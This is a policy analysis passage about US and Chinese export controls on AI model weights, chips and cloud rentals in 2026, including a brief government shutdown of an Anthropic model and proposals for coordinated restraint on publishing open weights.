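The order showed that a government can quickly cut off public access to a hosted model. Within five hours of a single letter, the general public could no longer use Fable 5 anywhere in the world. This was possible because Anthropic held the weights and complied.

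The order also showed that the government could not restrict foreigners alone, at least for a mass-market product and without warning. It did better with Mythos 5, after two weeks of negotiation produced a list of approved partners whose foreign employees could also use the model. Selective control seems workable when a developer has a few dozen customers it knows well. A developer with millions of users would have to collect proof of identity long before any order arrived, and many customers would dislike that.

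The shutdown probably did little to delay the spread of hacking abilities. It could block access to Fable 5 only while it lasted, and attackers had other models, including a strong open-weight one from Z.ai that came out within days. More than 80 security leaders signed a letter calling the shutdown reckless for this reason. Krikorian concedes that an export control "can buy friction and time", but does not think that friction amounts to safety.

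A short shutdown can still be useful if the developer spends it fixing something. If the bypass was as dangerous as Sacks said, closing the model for 18 days while Anthropic built a new classifier was a sensible precaution. If it was as minor as Anthropic said, hundreds of millions of people lost access to the model so that Anthropic could block something many weaker models would do anyway. In either case, the classifier was a more lasting result than the delay. An order to fix the flaw by a deadline might also have produced it, though Sacks said the government had first asked for a fix and failed to get one.

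The shutdown also took a tool away from defenders. Krikorian, whose organization makes Firefox, reports that its engineers fixed 271 bugs in a single release with help from Mythos Preview, the earlier model. By late May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had patched 97 of them. Losing Mythos 5 for two weeks therefore probably did less harm than Krikorian implies, at least for finding flaws, because the projects already had far more reports than they could handle. Losing a model that can also write patches would do more harm.

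#### A narrower power

Much of the criticism was about procedure, and Anthropic did not oppose government control in principle. Earlier in June, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should have the power to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, but he also wanted protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. On 12 June, the company complained that the government had used such a power without a clear process or technical facts.

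Rasser proposes that Congress create an independent agency whose response would depend on the severity of the threat. A narrow bypass might lead to a patch and closer monitoring, while a more serious one could lead to restricted access for certain customers or a temporary suspension of the model. Only an acute threat would justify an emergency order. The agency would review an urgent claim within 72 hours and could then impose a temporary remedy, but the order would lapse unless the agency published its reasons within 30 days.

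This range of responses would not have settled the June dispute by itself, because Anthropic would have put the bypass at the bottom of the scale and Sacks at the top. Rasser's proposal adds a third party to decide between them.

Anthropic has suggested criteria for that decision and is drafting them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The criteria would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Developers have an interest in a scale that rates most problems as minor, but an outside tester can check the first criterion by giving the same task to other models, as Anthropic did.

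Rasser would build the agency around CAISI, which has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that a properly equipped version would cost about $84 million a year. CAISI already had an agreement to test Anthropic's models before release. It could probably have determined within 72 hours whether GPT-5.5 could produce the same results as Fable 5, which was the main fact in dispute.

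## Whether chips and cloud computing are easier to control than weights

Many supporters of the AI Diffusion Rule relied mainly on its chip controls, partly because chips are easier to track than weights. A few companies, led by Nvidia, design the leading AI chips, and a handful of factories make them, mostly in Taiwan. Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate each country's share of the supply. Copies of a model do not pass through customs, so nobody could estimate their spread this way.

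Mistakes with chips also do less lasting damage than mistakes with weights, partly because a given number of chips soon becomes a small share of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continues, smuggled chips with computing power equal to 5 percent of one year's world sales would equal only 5 ÷ 2.5² = 0.8 percent of sales two years later.

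### What chips are for once weights have spread

The number of chips someone needs to run a stolen or downloaded model depends on how much they want it to do at once. One copy of Kimi K3 fills the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. If one copy can serve 100 people at a time, a company with a million simultaneous users would need 10,000 copies, or about 200,000 chips. An army running thousands of automated hackers at once would also need many chips.

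Training a successor takes a large cluster too. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the format developers commonly use for training, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. To train a model with 10^26 operations in 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds), a developer would need

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips.

A state that steals a leading model but has few chips will fall behind again when the next one comes out, unless it can steal that too.

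### The rental gap

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally avoid much of the chip control by renting, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009 that its rules did not cover computing power rented through the cloud. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a license to buy advanced chips, as BIS (2026) confirmed in its May guidance, but it could rent the same chips from a Singaporean company without one.

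BIS said in October 2023 that it was worried about this. National Law Review's May 2025 article *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that the AI Diffusion Rule was meant to close the gap with a warning to cloud providers, and that this warning depended on the rule's control on model weights. So when the government stopped enforcing the rule, it lost its main restriction on renting chips as well as its control on models.

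### The November 2026 rule

The new rule formally rescinded the old one and directly controls the supply of computing power. An exporter needs a license for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to companies from China, other embargoed countries or Macau. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. BIS reviews applications case by case and expects data centers to check who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

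"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Suppose a Malaysian company owns 4,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to Alibaba. Those 700 total about 11.1 million TPP, which is under the limit. If the company later rents Alibaba another 100, the total rises to 12.6 million and the company itself needs a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the owner had no part in the original export. The count also includes linked data centers, which share work and data over a network.

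Data centers that were already supplying this much computing power have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a license. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This threat will work best on operators that want to buy more American chips. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments could be challenged.

BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers or videos to social media users. The exemption avoids restricting ordinary business, but it may be hard to enforce because a company can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model.

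A separate provision requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. BIS chose these five because it saw a high risk that buyers there would pass chips on, and the commerce secretary can add others. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the exemption depends on monthly reports, and countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

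| | January 2025 rule, never enforced | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips for most countries | License or exception, with national allocations | No worldwide requirement, but licenses for five more countries |
| Chinese companies renting chips abroad | Limits tied mainly to training controlled models | License above 12 million TPP, for training or running models |
| Chinese companies renting chips in the United States | Warning to providers about export of the finished weights | No new restriction |
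| Closed model weights | License or exception, with security conditions | No control |

The 2026 rule is stricter than the old one on renting chips abroad, because it also covers running models and applies regardless of the size of the model the customer trains. But a Chinese company that rents chips under a license, or stays below the limit, can move its finished model to China without asking BIS for permission. An American developer can also place its own weights in a foreign data center without meeting the old security conditions.

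The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, since using chips there does not involve exporting them. *No Red Flags*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). American authorities could at least inspect such a site or cut off its customers.

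#### How much fits under the limit

Twelve million TPP is about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second in the usual training format, or 3 × 10^17 at 40 percent efficiency. At the lower speed, training a model with 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. Training one like Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations, would take about seven months. Training a trillion-weight model on answers that Alibaba allegedly collected from Claude, at an estimated 1.8 × 10^24 operations, would take about ten weeks.

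A Chinese company could therefore do a good deal of distillation on rented chips without its supplier needing a license under this provision. It might also rent slightly less than the limit from each of several unconnected data centers. That would be awkward for training, because the chips constantly exchange data, but it would work well for running many separate copies of a model.

### How well chip controls have held

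CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024. It also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) started with diverted or missing chips mentioned in indictments and investigative reporting, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this unit divides a chip's peak speed by that of an H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. After allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI estimated a total between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of all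 China's AI computing power. The low end is based on reported cases, and anything above it depends on how much smuggling the authorities and reporters missed.

Trade statistics provide a separate check on estimates of chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference, but so could shipping through a third port. At around $400,000 for a server with eight AI chips, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for about 64,000 chips, a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling by all routes.

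Nanos and colleagues found a much larger mismatch with Taiwan. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China. Most of this gap need not be smuggling, because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sent them. The category also includes ordinary, unrestricted servers. Better evidence of smuggling is that servers going to China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server.

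SemiAnalysis compared chip shipments with the data centers that companies report and concluded that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total ended up in China. That would power roughly a million H100s, along with the rest of their servers and cooling, which is within Epoch AI's range. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind this estimate, and outsiders cannot check all of it.

Some of the buyers are public institutions. C4ADS (2026), a research organization that investigates illicit trade, used trade data and Chinese government and company records to trace three likely routes to Chinese users, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutes.

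#### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, shows why chips are easier to track than weights but still difficult to track. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. It rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of the chips and could not find the other 50,000.

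Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of them. But Nvidia had given US officials a list of eight data center operators whose sites it had checked, and two of those operators denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. A developer could not audit stolen weights this way, because copying them leaves the original in place.

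The amount of power that chips need can also expose smuggling. OBON, a Bangkok company, reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers. Grunewald notes that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, in a country with only a few hundred in total. In most of the cases he describes, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had a clear use for and still received them. A seller that questions such an order may lose it to one that does not, much as a developer may lose a contract by insisting on better security.

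#### Renting and licensed sales

Renting is harder to measure than smuggling because the chips stay where they are supposed to be. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that American companies sold from 2022 through 2025. It subtracts sales to China, sales to companies without a cloud business, and chips set aside for leading American laboratories, which leaves about 9 million available to rent. That figure covers the whole rental market, not only China's share, but it is more than 13 times Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

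The US government has also loosened its own controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for sales of H200s and similar chips to China with case-by-case review. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, exporters must show that these sales will not exceed half of what they ship to American customers, measured by total processing performance (TPP). They must also list certain intended remote users.

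The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that this could allow up to a million chips, more than Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled through 2025. The chips would be useful, since IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips of the H200's generation. But permission alone did not bring many in. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China by November 2026.

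#### The first weeks of the new rule

Supply was already tightening before the November rule. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia had told its cloud partners abroad to keep at least 51 percent of their business non-Chinese, and that a rack of its B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the black market.

After the rule was issued, Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Nanos and colleagues add that some data centers with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips and that banks had put related loans on hold. These reports cover less than three weeks, and suppliers may resume shipping once they know which licenses BIS will grant. Still, the reports suggest that a chip rule can have large effects before BIS punishes anyone, because a few big companies control most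 of the supply and do not want to risk breaking the law.

### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

The controls appear to have had some effect despite leaks on this scale. Epoch AI's median estimate is that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, which is a tenth of what American companies had sold worldwide since 2022. American companies might have been ahead anyway because they spend more, but Chinese buyers would be unlikely to pay black-market prices if they could get all the chips they wanted legally. Chinese laboratories' alleged use of distillation to make up for a lack of computing power also suggests that the controls limited their supply.

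However, the best Chinese open models trailed the best closed ones by only about two to ten months in 2026. Moonshot may even have had access to restricted chips inside China. Chinese financing documents indicate that it rents banned Nvidia servers there from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

People disagree about the chip controls partly because they look at different effects. A company with few chips can put most of them into one good model and score well on benchmarks, yet still run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers than its rivals. A short lag in benchmark scores therefore doesn't rule out a serious chip shortage. Nobody knows how long the lag would have been without the controls. They may well have delayed the large-scale use of AI in China more than the development of China's best models.

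### Small groups

Chip controls do very little to stop a small group that has already downloaded a dangerous model from running it. The roughly 20 chips needed to hold a copy of Kimi K3 total about 316,000 TPP, less than 3 percent of the November limit. That limit applies only to companies from China, other embargoed countries and Macau. The 2025 rule would have let a single buyer in most countries import about 1,700 H100s a year without a license.

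BIS could not lower its limits far enough to stop such a group without also requiring licenses for banks, hospitals and universities that use a few dozen chips for ordinary work. Requiring cloud companies to watch for attacks would help against some groups that rent chips, but not against a group that owns them.

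## How rivals, allies and customers respond to controls

Other countries' reactions to export controls can lengthen the delay the controls cause or undo it. Supporters of controls expect them to preserve a lead that gives developers time to be careful. A developer with a one-year lead can spend three months testing a dangerous model and still be first, while one with a two-month lead would lose its place. Critics expect countries that are refused a technology to build their own, and perhaps to give it away to win customers.

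Suppose both are right, and a control sets a rival back six months but spurs it to make progress 20 percent faster than it otherwise would. The rival then gains back 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 months a year, so it recovers the whole delay in two and a half years. That might be acceptable to a government that wants half a year to fix vulnerable software, but not to one that wants to stay ahead for a decade.

A rival's substitute model increases the risk of misuse much more if the rival publishes the weights, because every criminal group that can rent a few dozen chips then has the capability. If the rival keeps the weights closed, only one more company has it.

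### After the June order

Alvin Graylin, a technology researcher at Stanford, and Jon Rosenwasser, a former finance chief of the US intelligence agencies, made the fullest argument that the June 2026 order backfired. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) lists several reactions from the weeks when Anthropic's models were restricted. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a license that lets anyone use and change it, and advertised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

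The Japanese lab Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defense contractor, urged customers around the world to use open-weight models so they could control their own future. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the three model releases were not a coincidence.

The advertising looks like a response to the order, but Z.ai cannot have developed GLM-5.2 in response to it. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 a.m. on 13 June, Beijing time, and training a leading model takes much longer than a day. At most, the order led Z.ai to release a finished model earlier or change its sales pitch.

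Z.ai had also chosen open release well before June. Its product director, Zixuan Li, said in November 2025 that openness was necessary "right now for people to use our models", Uren reports. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* traces China's shift to open weights to the rush that followed ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, when many laboratories built on Meta's open Llama model. The first US chip controls came weeks before ChatGPT, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the shift.

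Governments had also wanted sovereign AI for some time. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), Fordham law professor Sharma describes a 2025 Malaysian project that ran a DeepSeek model on Huawei chips. Malaysia's government retracted its announcement of the project within a day under American pressure. Sharma adds that the developers of Southeast Asia's main regional models mix American and Chinese base models to avoid depending on either country.

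The order did make hosted access less valuable. Supporters of the 2025 rule had defended its control on weights by pointing out that foreigners could still use American models over the internet. A Brazilian bank choosing between a hosted American model and a downloaded Chinese one now has to consider that a single letter could end the American service within hours, while the downloaded model would keep working. Bringing back a US control on weights might therefore push customers toward open models more strongly than the 2025 rule would have, even if the new control left hosted access alone.

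Graylin and Rosenwasser expect the lost trust to be hard to regain. They may be right, but they don't report how many customers left. A company that has built its software around one model is unlikely to replace it within 18 days.

### Who uses Chinese open models

Graylin and Rosenwasser take their usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models. They report that Chinese open models rose from less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 to "roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models" in 2026.

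The early part of that rise is better supported than the later part. Xinhua's *China's AI chip firms lead 2025 top 50 ranking* (2026) reports the Hurun research group's analysis of 100 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from an unnamed platform. Chinese open models' share of that traffic was 1.2 percent at the end of 2024 and later approached 30 percent at times. Xinhua published this in January 2026, so much of the growth came before the June order.

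The 61 percent figure counts only the top models. If those carried 60 percent of OpenRouter's traffic, for example, the Chinese models among them would have 0.61 × 0.6 ≈ 37 percent of the total. OpenRouter is also most useful to developers who compare prices and switch often. Its traffic excludes people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that run a downloaded model on their own computers, so it is a poor guide to the whole market.

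Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and that developers have made more than 200,000 models from Qwen. The article acknowledges that downloads do not necessarily lead to products.

#### American companies

The best evidence of serious business use of Chinese open-weight AI is a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published on 20 November after a seven-month investigation. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names the report's three main examples as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor.

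IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of these models, which is built into a larger system, could take six months.

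Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything. Sales figures are therefore a poor measure of how widely people use these models, and sanctions on payments to the developers would not have affected either company's use.

The committees concluded that American companies choose Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best. The 2025 rule would not have stopped American companies from obtaining American weights. The committees also began investigating in April 2026, two months before the order. Export controls therefore do little to explain why Airbnb or DoorDash adopted Chinese models. The controls may matter more to foreign customers, but low prices attract those customers too.

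The low prices may not last. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and rely on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing power. Sharma notes that Moonshot has reportedly tripled its revenue from hosted access since it released Kimi K3. A customer can keep the weights it has already downloaded, but it depends on the developer for the next version. Sharma thinks this dependence is still weak, because a government ministry, for example, could switch to an American model within a few months. It would grow if customers built tools and trained engineers around one family of models.

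The two committee chairmen, both Republicans, want a national effort to develop American models that companies can download and adapt. Sharma also wants better open American models, with affordable computing power to run them. This would help American companies compete, but it is worrying for proliferation. If each country tries to win users by publishing stronger weights, attackers get stronger models too.

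The government could try to promote open models that are good at business tasks and bad at hacking. Such models seem possible, since Kimi K3 does much better at everyday work than at writing exploits. But someone with the weights could train a model further on hacking tasks, so testers would need to check how easily it learns them.

### How Chinese developers have responded

Governments have controlled exports of chips for much longer than exports of model weights. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the chip controls "a cautionary tale" because the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed after three years of tighter restrictions. They suspect the controls pushed China to build a low-cost, self-sufficient industry and give its models away.

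There is some evidence of such a push. The top three companies in Hurun's 2025 ranking of Chinese AI firms all work on AI chips, which Hurun's chairman, Rupert Hoogewerf, attributed partly to American restrictions, according to Xinhua. Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on their products the day it was released in spring 2026, according to Sharma.

But the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the chip controls have so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies are finding ways around them. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, researchers who attended the major AI conference in Shanghai similarly describe the shortage of computing power as real and say Chinese companies are adapting to it.

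China's response to H200 chips suggests that the effects of denying exports may be hard to reverse. After Washington approved limited sales, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying the chips, even though they were better than the domestic ones available. Graylin and Rosenwasser see this as a sign that China is not racing at any cost. Beijing may also want to avoid depending again on a supplier it has already lost once.

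A control on closed weights gives Chinese developers much less to react to. They were not buying American weights, so a ban would have left them with nothing to replace. It would probably have done little to slow them or spur them on. Stronger measures have not stopped them from publishing models. Z.ai is on the Entity List and has still released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

It is also unclear whether a lead over China makes American developers more careful. For years, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind argued that they could not slow down because China would not. In June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei endorsed mandatory testing before release even though the best Chinese open models were only months behind, so he evidently did not need a large lead to change his position. Even with a longer lead over Chinese companies, American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would still have reason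 to hurry because they compete with each other.

### China's own draft controls

Chinese officials also considered controls in response to the growing power of their own models, holding closed-door talks that Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* dates to June 2026. The commerce ministry led the talks, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. When the talks became public in July, FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) described the idea as mirroring the American order against Anthropic.

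China's commerce ministry condemned the American rule in January 2025, including its control on "model parameters", another name for weights. It said the rule obstructed normal trade between China and third parties, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules*. On 16 October 2026, the ministry proposed its own control.

The June order was at most one of the causes. AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials were also worried about models with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos. *China's “AI Ban” Shakes the World* (Rong, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, stresses the case of Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and key staff to Singapore in 2025, and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026, before Lutnick sent his letter.

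#### What the draft covers

China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its science ministry have proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a license. Twenty-three concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The public could comment until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign ownership, even if the deal is already under way.

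According to Rong, the draft would restrict a large model's core technology if training took at least 10^26 operations, if the model has at least two trillion weights, or if it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. It would also restrict models trained on what China classifies as "important data" and ban exports of those trained on "core data".

The first threshold is the same as in the American rule, but a model needs to meet only one of the three. The ranking test could therefore cover a very capable model that a developer had trained efficiently, which the American rule would have missed. Its weakness is that a dangerous model would drop out of the top ten once enough better ones existed, even though it would still be just as dangerous.

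*The Ministry of Commerce Explains the Revised Catalogue*, a Xinhua report by Xie and Huang (2026), describes how the draft treats use abroad. The test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A company that installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers is exporting technology and needs a license. If it installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad, where the ministry considers the risk easier to control, it can get an automatic license. The controls don't cover access through an API, a website or an app, or running a small version of a model on a user's own device.

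| | US rule, January 2025 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for models | At least 10^26 training operations | 10^26 operations, two trillion weights or a top-ten ranking |
| Copy for a foreign customer | License, or an exception for companies from 18 places | License |
| Developer's own servers abroad | Exception, with security conditions | Automatic license |
| Hosted access | No new limits | Outside the controls |
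| Publishing new weights | No license needed | Automatic license |
| Weights already public | Not controlled | Not controlled |

Both governments planned to treat friendly countries better. The United States had its list of 18 places, and the Chinese ministry promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China set up in Shanghai.

#### The treatment of open models

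The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it will not affect most of the Chinese models that foreigners use. Rong points out that Kimi K3 exceeds the limit of two trillion weights but is exempt because Moonshot has published it. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds the limit, but it is closed and so does not qualify for that exemption. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software flaws, even though anyone could already download GLM-5.3.

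In the United States, export controls do not apply when a developer publishes a new model's weights. In China, publishing a listed technology would count as an export and require a license. The ministry says it will grant such licenses almost as soon as companies apply. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes a state-affiliated account saying that both companies had permission within six days of the announcement.

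This step will cause very little delay for now, but it gives the Chinese government a routine point at which it could hold a release back. The 2025 American rule gave the US government no equivalent. The step's effect will depend largely on whether Chinese officials treat a general model that writes good exploits as a banned technology for generating malicious code.

Beijing could already stop a company from publishing a model's weights, so Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Uren predicted in July that the Chinese government would not be comfortable with open release for long, but Z.ai has since published GLM-5.3.

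In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks with a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee. A similar attack on Chinese banks would give Beijing a much stronger reason to hold models back, and might change officials' minds.

### If both countries held back

Two supplier countries could achieve more together than either could alone, but only if they also restricted open weights. Suppose a criminal group cannot steal, distill or train a model, so it has to wait for an open one. After an American company finishes a closed model, a Chinese developer could publish an open equivalent in month 6, an American developer in month 10 and a developer elsewhere in month 15. If only the United States restricted open weights, the group would still get a model in month 6.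 If only China did, the group would wait until month 10, and if both did, until month 15.

| Who stops publication | First open equivalent | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Chinese, month 6 | None |
| The United States alone | Chinese, month 6 | None |
| China alone | American, month 10 | 4 months |
| Both | Elsewhere, month 15 | 9 months |

The dates are invented, but the order of the first two reflects the market in 2026, when the best open models were Chinese. As written, both controls leave this group in the first row, because the American rule exempted publication and the Chinese draft makes its approval almost automatic.

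Parallel restrictions by the United States and China would also ease the fear of losing customers. If only one country acted, businesses that wanted open models could turn to the other's. If both held back the same dangerous models, neither would gain customers at the other's expense, although developers in France, Japan or the Emirates might. The restrictions would have to include those countries before long, or developers there would determine when such models became openly available.

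Compliance would be easier to check than under most arms agreements, because anyone can see a public release of weights, whereas a secret transfer is hard to detect. The agreement would cover only what developers publish, so neither side would have to give up a capability for its own use. China also has some of the necessary regulatory processes. Developers there must pass a security assessment before offering a model to the public, and Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 models registered by the end of 2025.

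The harder problem for the United States and China is agreeing on which models are too dangerous to publish. Hacking is the obvious place to start, because both governments have already taken action against it. They would need a shared test, and each would probably suspect the other of proposing one that its own companies could pass. China would also be giving up more, because its companies rely on open release to win users while they are behind. It might ask for looser chip controls in return, which would help Chinese developers train stronger models.

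In CCTV News' *Ministry of Commerce Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Catalogue* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce calls for international cooperation on the spread of AI technology and the loss of control over it. The ministry gives misuse by non-state groups as a reason for the draft, and American officials gave similar reasons for their own controls.

The autumn 2026 talks gave the two governments ways to discuss this issue but did not settle it. According to AsiaOne, they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents in September, having already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. The channel could help one government warn the other about an attack, but neither could use it to recover weights that had already been published.

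China's draft export controls on AI technology added to tension with the United States. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports that the two countries had just agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods. Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist quoted in the article, warned that Washington might respond with its own restrictions.
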